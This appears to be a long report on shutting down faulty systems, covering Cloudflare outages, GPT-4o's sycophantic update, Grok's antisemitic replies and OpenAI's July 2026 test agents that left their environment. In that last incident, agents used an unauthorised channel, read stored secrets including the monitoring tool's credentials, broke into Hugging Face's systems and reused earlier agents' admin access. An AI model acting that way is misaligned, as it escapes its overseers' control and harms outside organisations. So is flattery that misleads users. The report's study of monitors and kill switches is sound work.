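Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older version of the proxy to a newer one. The newer version crashed, while the older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites with rules against bots blocked large numbers of human visitors. Websites on the older version that did not use the score in their rules were unaffected.

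A score of zero was a poor fallback because it looked like a real score. Citigroup's order screen had the same weakness when it used −1 in place of a missing price. If the older proxy had marked requests as "not scored", each website's operator could have decided what to do with them.

### Three hours to restore an old file

| Time on 18 November (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
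| 11:28 | Visitors to customers' websites see the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem, and staff start investigating a minute later |
| 13:05 | Staff route two internal services around the failing proxy |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the cause |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the release of new files and confirm that an old one works |
| 14:30 | The old file is on all servers, and most traffic flows again |
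| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Independent measurements agree on the start. ThousandEyes recorded failures from about 11:30 and noted that the servers could be reached but returned errors.

Staff took 129 minutes from the first errors to find the cause and another 53 to restore a good file. Engineers were changing the database permissions gradually, so for a while only some of the databases produced bad files. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack because faults inside a system rarely behave like that. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page also went down, although it runs entirely outside the company's network, and some of the team took this as a sign that someone was attacking both.

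Releasing the permission change gradually made the fault harder to find, although gradual release usually helps. The change reached the databases in stages, but the file it corrupted went to every server at once. Nobody was comparing the updated databases with the rest, so the staged release gave no warning and only made the symptoms come and go.

The bypass at 13:05 switched two services to an earlier version of the proxy, where the same fault did less damage. They were Workers KV, a data store that many of Cloudflare's own products use, and Access, which checks the logins of customers' employees. The bypass didn't cover ordinary websites, which had to wait until Cloudflare restored the old file.

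Prince's list of repairs includes "more global kill switches for features". A switch for Bot Management could have shortened the 18 November outage by up to 53 minutes, because staff could have turned the module off as soon as they suspected it. It could not have helped in the 129 minutes before that, when they did not know which module to turn off.

### Tools that ran on the failing platform

Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products. This is a strong test of the products, but it also meant that the outage affected the tools needed to end it. In its *Code Orange* plan, Cloudflare acknowledges that security systems kept some staff from the tools they needed in both outages. The plan also describes circular dependencies, in which a repair tool relies on the system that needs repair. The company had emergency ("break glass") access, but only for a handful of people and a limited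 set of tools.

Customers had the same problem. The login page of Cloudflare's dashboard, where customers change their settings, uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human. Turnstile was down, so anyone who was not already logged in could not log in. A customer who wanted to switch off Bot Management for a single website, or move the website away from Cloudflare, might not have been able to. The dashboard became unreliable again from 14:40 to 15:30, after traffic had returned, because a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed it.

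The software for diagnosing errors also slowed down pages that still worked, because it used so much computing power attaching extra debugging information to the many crashes.

Repair tools that fail along with the platform are an example of a shared fault. To avoid this, emergency access needs its own login, network route and copy of the instructions. It is also a security risk because it bypasses the normal checks. A carelessly stored emergency credential would be even more dangerous than the token the PocketOS agent found. Such credentials should expire quickly and trigger an alert whenever anyone uses them.

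### The kill switch of 5 December

In the first week of December, the makers of React, a popular tool for building websites, disclosed a flaw that let attackers run their own code on a website's server. The React team gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to TechInformed (2025). Cloudflare inspects incoming requests for attacks of this kind, but it held only the first 128 kilobytes of each request in memory to do so. It began raising this limit to one megabyte to protect more websites that use React.

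Cloudflare (2025) described what happened next in an account published the same day. Engineers released the larger memory setting gradually, then noticed that an internal tool for testing new security rules did not support it. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch. The switch used a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

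Each of Cloudflare's security rules has a filter, which selects traffic, and an action, such as "block" or "log". An action called "execute" runs another set of rules and collects their results. The test tool relied on a rule of this type. Staff followed the standard procedure for the kill switch, which they had used several times in earlier incidents, but nobody had applied the switch to an "execute" rule before.

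The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code still tried to collect the rule's results, which did not exist, and this caused an error. Every website that used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's standard set of security rules returned error pages for almost all requests. Those websites accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's HTTP (web) traffic. The bug had been in the code for many years.

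The change went out at 08:47 and had reached every server by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic had recovered by 09:12. Because the fast configuration system took only a minute each to spread the fault and remove it, staff spent nearly all of the 25 minutes finding the cause and deciding what to do.

The proxies swapped roles between the two outages:

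| | Older proxy | Newer proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Stayed up, with a bot score of zero for all requests | Returned error pages |
| 5 December | Returned error pages for customers with the standard rules | No errors |

Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy only temporarily, during a migration, but this limited the damage in both outages because the versions did not share the same bugs. Once the migration is complete, a bug in the newer proxy could affect everyone.

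The kill switch's past success was poor evidence that it would work this time. Turning off a component puts the rest of the system into a state that it may never have been in before, and that state depends on the type of component. The refund shop could have the same problem if its returns page waits for the agent's answer before displaying anything. Switching off the agent would then freeze the page and keep customers from reaching the manual refund desk. To test the switch properly, the shop would have to turn off the agent and then try to get a refund.

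### What Cloudflare changed by spring 2026

Both outages began with a configuration change that reached the whole network at once. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees, then to some free customers, then to growing shares of everyone else, and automatically reversed a release if error rates rose. Configuration changes skipped these steps. The system that distributes them reaches 90 percent of servers within seconds, which lets customers block an attacker immediately.

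Under its *Code Orange* programme, Cloudflare put the repairs ahead of all other work. In spring 2026 it reported that the programme was complete and described the results.

**Gradual release of configuration.** A new system, Snapstone, bundles a configuration change into a package and releases it in stages. At each stage it checks health measures chosen by the responsible team and reverses the change if they get worse. It can handle both data files, like the one in November, and on-off settings, like the one in December. Its protection depends on which measures the team chooses. Checking error rates would have caught the newer proxy's crash in November but not the older proxy's false scores, which produced no errors.

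If a service cannot use a new configuration, it now keeps the last one that worked. Where no old version is available, each team has decided whether its service should fail open or closed. Bot Management fails open. If the November file appeared again, Cloudflare expects its systems would detect the problem before the file reached more than a small percentage of traffic.

Cloudflare now has several independent copies of the service that runs customers' own programs on its network. The copies serve different groups of customers, and one that serves only free customers gets new versions first. A bad version should therefore break the programs of only a small share of free customers before the system reverses it. This is hard on those customers, but they bear the risk in return for free use. The company released changes to this service more than 50 times in one week, so releasing in stages need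 not slow development. In spring 2026 it was still extending the arrangement to other systems.

Cloudflare examined which tools its staff need in an emergency to see what is happening, find faults and make changes. It then built backup ways to get authorisation for 18 important services, along with emergency scripts.

After exercises in small teams, Cloudflare held a drill for its whole engineering department on 7 April 2026, with more than 200 participants. Staff who have only read about an emergency login are likely to be slow with it, and may find that it no longer works. A drill is most useful if it disables what a real outage would disable. If the ordinary login still works, participants may use it out of habit and leave the backup untested.

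Cloudflare also wrote down its engineering rules in a document called the Codex. AI reviewers check all new code against it and flag violations for a person to examine. The company believes these rules would have prevented both outages. That is convincing for the November outage, because one rule now bans the exact instruction that crashed the proxy. It is less certain for the December outage, because the relevant rule would have been a broad one about checking inputs, and the bug had already gone unnoticed for years.

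### Whether a kill switch should also go out in stages

Releasing every change gradually conflicts with the purpose of a kill switch, which is to stop something everywhere at once. A global kill switch caused the second outage, after Cloudflare had responded to the first by promising more of them.

Applying the switch in stages would have greatly reduced the damage on 5 December. Errors on 28 percent of traffic for 25 minutes are equivalent to losing all traffic for 7 minutes. If Cloudflare had first applied the switch to 1 percent of its servers, and the alerts had taken three minutes, as they did that day, but then triggered an automatic reversal, the damage would have been equivalent to losing all traffic for about half a second.

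A staged shutdown would have been disastrous at Knight Capital. If its faulty router had run on many servers, staff might have shut it down in ten equal groups of servers, five minutes apart. The first group would have stopped at once and the last after 45 minutes, for an average delay of 22.5 minutes. With losses of $10 million a minute, that delay would have cost about $225 million.

Knight's router was losing money every second, whereas Cloudflare's test tool was harmless and turning it off could have waited until the afternoon. The engineers released the urgent protection against the React flaw in stages, but turned off the test tool instantly because the kill switch happened to use the fast route. The *Code Orange* plan says near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". A sensible rule would reserve the fast route for stopping harm that is already under way, and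 treat switching off anything else as an ordinary change.

Some emergencies will still require turning a component off everywhere at once, and a company can make this safer by testing it beforehand. It can turn off each component on a small group of servers on a quiet day, fix whatever breaks, and repeat the test when the software changes. Using the kill switch in an emergency then puts the network into a state already tested on some of its servers. One such test on an "execute" rule would probably have revealed the December bug.

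Companies can also run a short trial of the switch during the emergency. Three minutes on 1 percent of servers would have been enough to detect the December fault. However, the trial lets whatever the switch is supposed to stop continue for three more minutes, which would have done no harm with the test tool but would have lost Knight about $30 million. Companies can estimate the harm from this delay for each component in advance and decide which switches should skip the trial.

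Cloudflare says in its spring report that internal configuration changes "in most cases" no longer reach the network instantly, but it does not list the exceptions or explain how staff would now stop a harmful component quickly.

Gradual release has drawbacks outside emergencies too. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, argues that it slows every change and makes little sense for small companies, which usually gain more from speed than from perfect stability. It makes more sense for very large systems. Gergely lists several major outages that began with a change made everywhere at once, including one at Google after a policy setting spread worldwide within seconds. In 2023 the monitoring company Datadog lost $5 million when its servers all installed an operating-system update within the same period. Using three cloud providers did not protect Datadog, because its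 servers at all three ran the same update.

### Later outages

Cloudflare's repair programme caused its next serious outage. On 20 February 2026 the company released an automated task to replace the risky manual removal of internet address ranges that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task was supposed to retrieve only the ranges awaiting deletion from a database, but its request named that filter without giving it a value. The database server treated the filter as missing and returned every range, and the task began deleting them all.

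The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges in 50 minutes, making the services that used them unreachable. It worked through the list one part at a time, which spared most customers, because deleting everything at that pace would have taken more than three hours. But it had no health checks between the parts, and it stopped only because an engineer found it and shut it down. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. The task removed about 22 ranges a minute, so a breaker set to trip after 50 withdrawals would have stopped it in less than three minutes.

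Restoring the ranges took much longer than stopping the task. Many customers could restore their own in the dashboard, but the task had also deleted the settings of about 300 ranges, and engineers had to restore those on every server. The web-software company Laravel (2026) found the dashboard option locked and lost service for about 3 hours and 15 minutes. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, an hour less.

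Cloudflare had tested how customers would remove a range, but not a task that removed ranges without a customer's request. Collins and Hicks, in *When the Cloud Goes Down*, conclude that automated processes need safeguards in proportion to how much damage they could do. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, notes more sympathetically that the company was already building a system that could have restored the ranges quickly, but it was not ready, and that a known risk remains until the work to remove it is complete. The repairs promised in November were also unfinished when the 5 December outage happened.

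Since the programme ended, Cloudflare has had many smaller problems. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History*, which copies notices from the company's status page, counts 78 to 101 incidents a month from April to October 2026. Most recent ones were minor and limited to one region or product. A more serious one on 1 July slowed traffic in North America for about ten hours, according to IsDown's *Cloudflare is investigating issues with network performance in ENAM and WNAM, US* (2026). On 3 December, outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026) reported slow connections in Dallas and Amsterdam.

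None of these resembles the global failures of late 2025, but this is weak evidence that the repairs work. Prince described the November outage as the company's worst since 2019. If failures on that scale normally happen once in six years, seven or eight months without one would be likely even if Cloudflare had changed nothing. A record of bad changes that Snapstone caught early would be better evidence.

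Cloudflare's dashboard partly failed on 26 November 2026, but outages.live reports that stored pages and security features continued to work. Component isolation seems to have succeeded, though the repairs may not be the reason. Cloudflare described a similar dashboard failure in September 2025, before either of the big outages, and its servers kept delivering stored pages then too.

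## Correcting a chatbot that fails without crashing: GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

A chatbot can do harm without producing any errors, unlike the Cloudflare failure, which staff noticed within minutes because websites were returning error pages. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. In July, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Both kept answering promptly and fluently, so an ordinary error log would have looked normal.

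### The parts of a live chatbot

A chatbot consists of a model and the software around it, and its operator can change several parts without retraining the model. These include the system prompt, which is the instructions the model receives with every conversation, filters that block certain messages or replies, and tools such as web search. The examples below come from OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok and owns X.

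| Part | Example from 2025 | Time taken | What else the change affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | OpenAI tells GPT-4o to avoid flattery | Overnight | Every conversation, including those without the fault |
| Filter | xAI blocks hate speech before Grok posts | Same day | Harmless replies that resemble the blocked ones |
| Tool | xAI tells Grok 4 not to search the web for facts about itself | About a week after the model's release | Questions about Grok that need a search |
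| Single feature | xAI turns off Grok's replies on X | Same day | Everyone who uses the feature |
| Model version | OpenAI returns to an earlier GPT-4o | About 24 hours | Improvements that came with the update |

Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI addressed this only with an instruction to avoid searching in such cases, and Willison notes that it later added the words "even when asked". Withdrawing the search tool for these questions would have been more reliable, but a program would first have to recognise them.

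Operators can also restrict a feature without turning it off. In January 2026 xAI limited Grok's image tool to paying users after people used it to make sexual deepfakes. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) called this "a blunt instrument", since anyone could buy a month's subscription and continue.

### The tests that the GPT-4o update passed

OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score a model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

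The company had several ways to catch the problem before release:

- Automated evaluations covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do, not on flattery.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some thought it felt "slightly off", but they described a change in tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

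OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company released the update despite the testers' unease because the results were good. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared because it measured users' ratings and preferences, and training had just rewarded the model for good ratings. A model that learned to please people would do well in both training and the test. Similarly, the refund shop's breaker and dashboard would both be wrong if they relied on the same faulty log. The expert testers came closest to an independent check, but OpenAI overruled them.

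OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. This will probably delay some good updates, because testers could call almost any change of style "slightly off". A delay of a few days to turn their unease into a measurable test seems reasonable.

### A new prompt, then the old model

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
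| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the earlier model |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the earlier model, and paying users get it later in the day |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own account, but the order in which users got the earlier model back comes from a post by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported by The Decoder (2025). Altman had already admitted on the Sunday that the model was "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

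Outsiders extracted both versions of the system prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old wording, but OpenAI later said the "vibe" phrase was not the cause and the new prompt was a temporary workaround. The mistaken diagnosis did little harm because OpenAI could restore the earlier model without knowing the cause.

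OpenAI took about 24 hours to return to the earlier model because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. By then, some people had been using the flattering version for about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If OpenAI had limited the release to 5 percent of users during its two days of monitoring, the update would have reached about 25 million people. But a smaller release would also have produced fewer complaints, and OpenAI's formal tests had already missed the problem.

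OpenAI gave users little help in recognising the fault. On 25 April its *Model Release Notes* mentioned "subtle changes" that would make GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. OpenAI later admitted that it had said too little in the notes, and promised to list known limitations with future updates.

### Grok's extra instructions

xAI traced Grok's fault to "upstream" code, which prepares the text that the model receives, not to a newly trained model. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to this code began adding instructions to that text that xAI had stopped using.

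Staff removed lines and tested the result to find the harmful ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three lines they identified. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. Grok was therefore likely to answer a hateful post with a hateful reply.

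The instructions were live for 16 hours. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July but didn't turn off Grok's replies on X until about 3:13 p.m., so Grok kept posting for more than three hours while staff investigated. Knight Capital also left its router connected while it looked for the cause of its own failure. xAI could have turned off the replies before investigating, which would have disabled only an optional feature.

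The shutdown could be narrow because, according to xAI, no other service using its Grok models was affected. It may not have been complete at first. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR story, reports that Grok seemed to stop giving public text replies on Tuesday afternoon but still produced images for a while. A kill switch for a feature should cover every kind of output, since images can also carry hateful messages.

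That evening xAI announced that it was removing inappropriate posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported the announcement about three hours after the shutdown. Deleting a post limits how many more people see it, but others may already have read or copied it.

xAI then deleted the added instructions and simulated the posts and threads that had provoked the bad replies. Dataconomy (2025) reports that it reinstated Grok's account on Saturday 12 July. The feature was thus off for about four days after a fault that had lasted 16 hours. This seems a sensible ratio, because turning the replies back on too soon would have risked a second round of public abuse.

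The NPR story instead links the behaviour to an instruction added over the weekend for Grok to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. xAI removed that line on Tuesday as well. Both changes may have contributed. xAI's line-by-line tests are better evidence than the timing alone, but its statement describes the tests without giving their results.

### Safeguards that xAI had promised in May

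Grok had already had a prompt fault that spring. Early on 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to its system prompt, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat quotes xAI's promise to publish its prompts so the public could review every change. xAI also planned a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers that automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

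Neither measure prevented the July incident. A published prompt shows the text a company has stored, but not necessarily what other code adds before the model reads it. A better check would record the complete text the model receives and alert staff when it contains lines nobody has approved. It could have alerted them within minutes of the update on 7 July, before anyone had to judge the chatbot's replies.

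xAI described the fault as independent of the language model. That is fair as an account of the repair, which did not require a new model. But the instructions could only draw out what the model was able to write. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such models learn from unfiltered online data and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. A filter on the replies is therefore still useful after the instructions are gone.

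### Which remedy to use first

The two incidents suggest an order of remedies for a live model:

1. If the harm is serious and confined to one feature, turn off that feature.
2. Otherwise, reduce the harm quickly with a filter or a change to the prompt.
3. Restore the last version known to work of whichever part is faulty.
4. Find the cause, test the repair on the inputs that triggered the fault, and turn the feature back on.

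xAI began by turning off a feature and OpenAI by changing a prompt. OpenAI could not have isolated its fault in the same way because the flattery affected ordinary conversation, which is most of what ChatGPT does. Turning it off would have taken away a service used by hundreds of millions of people, most of whom the update probably annoyed more than it harmed. The case for a shutdown would have been stronger if OpenAI had found the model encouraging people in danger.

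A prompt is quick to change, but new wording is untested. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that the company added to Claude Code, its programming agent, on 16 April 2026. The instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later found a drop of 3 percent on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. An operator in a hurry will have much less time to test, so restoring an earlier prompt is safer than writing a new one, provided the prompt caused the fault.

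Parts that an operator can change separately may still depend on each other. Anthropic wrote its length limits for a wordy new model, Claude Opus 4.7, but they also made the older Opus 4.6 worse. An operator that restores an old model but keeps the newer prompt may create a combination that nobody has tested. It helps to record which model, prompt and settings worked together, and to restore them as a set.

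Users may also object to a change of model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), thousands of users reportedly criticized the removal of older models, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users of AI companions grieved over a personality update. The flattering version of GPT-4o was only days old when OpenAI withdrew it. Withdrawing a personality that people had known for a year would have been harder, which is another reason to detect such faults early.

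### Why silent faults last for days

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 incidents in systems made of several AI components. They took 97 from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies' anonymised reports. Each incident had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted on-call staff.

In 51 percent of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing its health checks. These silent faults took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true average for silent faults may be longer, because the study could not include faults that nobody had found.

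One company's system answered questions by first retrieving relevant documents. To compare a question with a document, it turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A scheduled job re-embedded the documents with a new model, but the system kept using the old model for questions. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The system still retrieved the usual number of documents and wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones. This continued for nine days, until a user complained.

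The large AI companies have had similar delays. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally lowered a setting for how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking, and restored it on 4 February. In Claude Code, a bug introduced on 26 March repeatedly discarded the agent's earlier reasoning, which made the agent forgetful. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

User complaints are a slow way to find such faults because some people always complain. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers three bugs in August and September 2025, one of which sent some requests to the wrong type of server. That bug affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Because the three bugs caused different symptoms on different systems, they looked like random variation. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because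 Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company decided to run quality tests continuously on the live service, not only before release.

### What breakers and isolation did in the tests

Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components, including a document retriever, a language model and a program that ran tools. They injected 23 kinds of fault, one for each type they had identified in the incidents, and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each protection.

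A fault spread to an average of 3.8 components without circuit breakers and 0.4 with them. The breakers opened after five failures in 30 seconds and returned a prepared fallback response.

Component isolation cut the share of simultaneous requests affected by a fault from 78 percent to 28 percent. Each component had its own memory, network connections and quota of calls to outside services, so a runaway tool could not use up the resources the retriever needed. Isolation raised peak memory use by 18 percent. But it does not stop a retriever from passing irrelevant documents to the model, so it would have done little about the nine-day fault.

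Several limits make these figures a poor guide to what another company should expect:

- All the tests used one system under controlled conditions. A live service may have more than 20 components, or people who approve some of the steps.
- For recovery time, the study compared systems using three or more protections with systems that had only unstructured monitoring. The average fell from 28.7 minutes to 8.4. This baseline is weak, because many teams already retry failed requests after increasing delays.
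- The 53 company incidents came from only a few organisations, and the open-source ones mostly involved LangChain and LlamaIndex.

One of the incidents also looks wrong as printed. Results were reportedly lost because a threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, but Python and TypeScript, the languages involved, ordinarily store those two numbers identically. This does not affect the fault-injection results, but it is a reason to be cautious about details in the incident reports.

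### What a circuit breaker for AI has to measure

A breaker that counts only errors would not have tripped on GPT-4o's flattering answers or Grok's antisemitic ones, just as it would not have tripped on the refund agent's wrongful payments. Paul and Nandy therefore argue that a breaker for AI must also monitor output quality, for example how relevant the retrieved documents are or how coherent the answer is.

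Paul and Nandy also tested quality gates, which check what one component passes to the next. One gate required an average similarity of at least 0.62 between the question and the retrieved documents. It would have caught the nine-day fault at once, since the similarity had fallen to 0.41. A second gate checked whether the answer agreed with the documents. The gates caught 73 percent of silent faults and added a median of 120 milliseconds per request. Where that delay matters, they suggest running the checks in the background to alert staff, and holding back only high-stakes answers until the checks finish.

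Quality scores are noisier than error codes, so a breaker that relies on them needs a carefully chosen threshold. Suppose a chatbot answers ten requests a second and an automatic grader wrongly fails 2 percent of good answers. In 30 seconds the grader will wrongly fail about six of 300 answers, enough to trip a breaker set at five failures. Raising the threshold to 15 failures, or 5 percent, would still cause three or four false alarms a day. Applying the same 5 percent threshold over five minutes would almost eliminate them, but the breaker would respond more slowly to a real fault.

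The score must also measure the right thing. A breaker triggered by thumbs-down ratings would probably have missed the GPT-4o fault, because users in the A/B test liked the new version. OpenAI did better in June 2025 with o4-mini, a smaller model. The company's automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content after an update meant to improve response length, and the company withdrew the update less than a week after release. Flagged content was a useful signal because it did not depend on whether users liked the update.

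When the breaker opens, the chatbot needs a fallback. A document system can return a message that it found no reliable answer. For a general chatbot, the best fallback is probably the previous model, but the operator has to keep it ready on enough servers to take over the traffic. OpenAI took 24 hours to return to the earlier GPT-4o, which suggests that this is difficult for a service as large as ChatGPT.

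## Stopping many agents at once: OpenAI and US banks after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into other organisations' systems, chiefly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had to stop many agents in separate test runs, whereas xAI could turn off a single feature when Grok misbehaved. OpenAI's staff also did not know at first which runs were responsible.

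The tests measured how capable the models were at hacking, so OpenAI ran the models without the filters, system prompts and automatic reviewer that it uses in its products. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often deployed agents would compromise infrastructure, but better evidence of what stopping them involves, because a company running hundreds of agents would also have to interpret alerts, decide who may act and find every running copy. OpenAI's task was easier in one respect because no customers depended on the agents it had to stop.

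### From the first alert to the last shutdown

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a test run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after agents' activity brings down a shared internal service. They take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
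| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The security tool raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff start to stop the active runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI has fully blocked new launches of the test |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family of models |

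On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. The alert was about unusual use of internal accounts, and staff only later connected it to the tests. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool, leaving staff with less reason to stop anything.

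A faster response that day would not have protected Hugging Face, because that intrusion had ended on 13 July. The better opportunities came earlier. In late May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel. The leaders of the 5 July response did not know about that channel. They secured the shared service and let the tests resume two days later, and by 8 July agents had internet access again. Knight Capital had responded just as narrowly to a smaller trading error in October 2011, the year before it lost $460 million.

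Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had created, so in the first hours of 20 July staff deleted 22 administrator accounts and shut down six groups of programs. Such leftovers are dangerous because other agents can use them. On 19 July, agents running a different model had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy of the model. By 23 July it had reports that everything using that family of models had shut down, but a little-used version turned up six days later. A company can stop only the agents it knows about, so its records have to include old and experimental versions.

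### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it generates text and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity being monitored.

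OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as those for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, the staff on call would need a good reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, the pause would have been due at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the secrets. But that alert came from a different tool and pointed to accounts, so staff might still not have known what to pause.

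If both steps use their full 30 minutes, an hour passes between detection and the pause. That would probably have been fast enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where more than eleven hours passed between the first leak of data and the agents' first commands on its servers. It would be far too slow for an agent like the one at PocketOS, which deleted a database in nine seconds, so actions that can do damage in seconds still need a hard limit.

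The 30-minute rule is an instruction to staff that the software does not enforce. In August 2026, OpenAI was building a system that would terminate a test automatically if nobody answered the page within a short time, so that the test would fail closed. This would protect against a missed alert, but not against a wrong decision like the one staff made when they responded to the alert on 27 June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets a longer-term goal of fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would remove that decision from staff.

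False alarms do more harm when shutdown is automatic. Suppose the monitor checks 10,000 runs a day and wrongly raises its most severe alert for 1 in 5,000. If the alerts went to staff, they would get two false pages a day and could usually dismiss them before anything stopped. A fully automatic system would interrupt two healthy runs every day. That may be acceptable for short tests that are easy to repeat, but it would be a serious problem for a long training run.

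### Choosing what to halt

OpenAI is also developing a tool that would let staff halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or test. The events of July show why it needs more than one of these options. Two models took part in the Hugging Face intrusion and a third was involved on 19 July, so stopping one model's agents would not have stopped the others. Halting one type of test would have stopped every model taking it, but not the same models' other work.

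Without such a tool, a company must either find the runs one by one or stop almost everything. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models on research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload before letting it restart, and many were still paused in mid-August.

OpenAI separately paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI did so partly because of the incident and partly because it had found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy.

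### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

Staff paged for a severe alert can now end the experiment themselves. For larger decisions, OpenAI promised in August to define who may pause or terminate activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It was still deciding which teams must join each response.

Deciding who may restart a system deserves as much care as deciding who may stop it. The tests had already stopped once, and the break-in happened after they resumed on 7 July. Someone who needs the test results has a reason to consider the problem solved, so it would be sensible to require approval from a person outside the project. That person would also need to see the earlier warnings, including those that seemed minor at the time.

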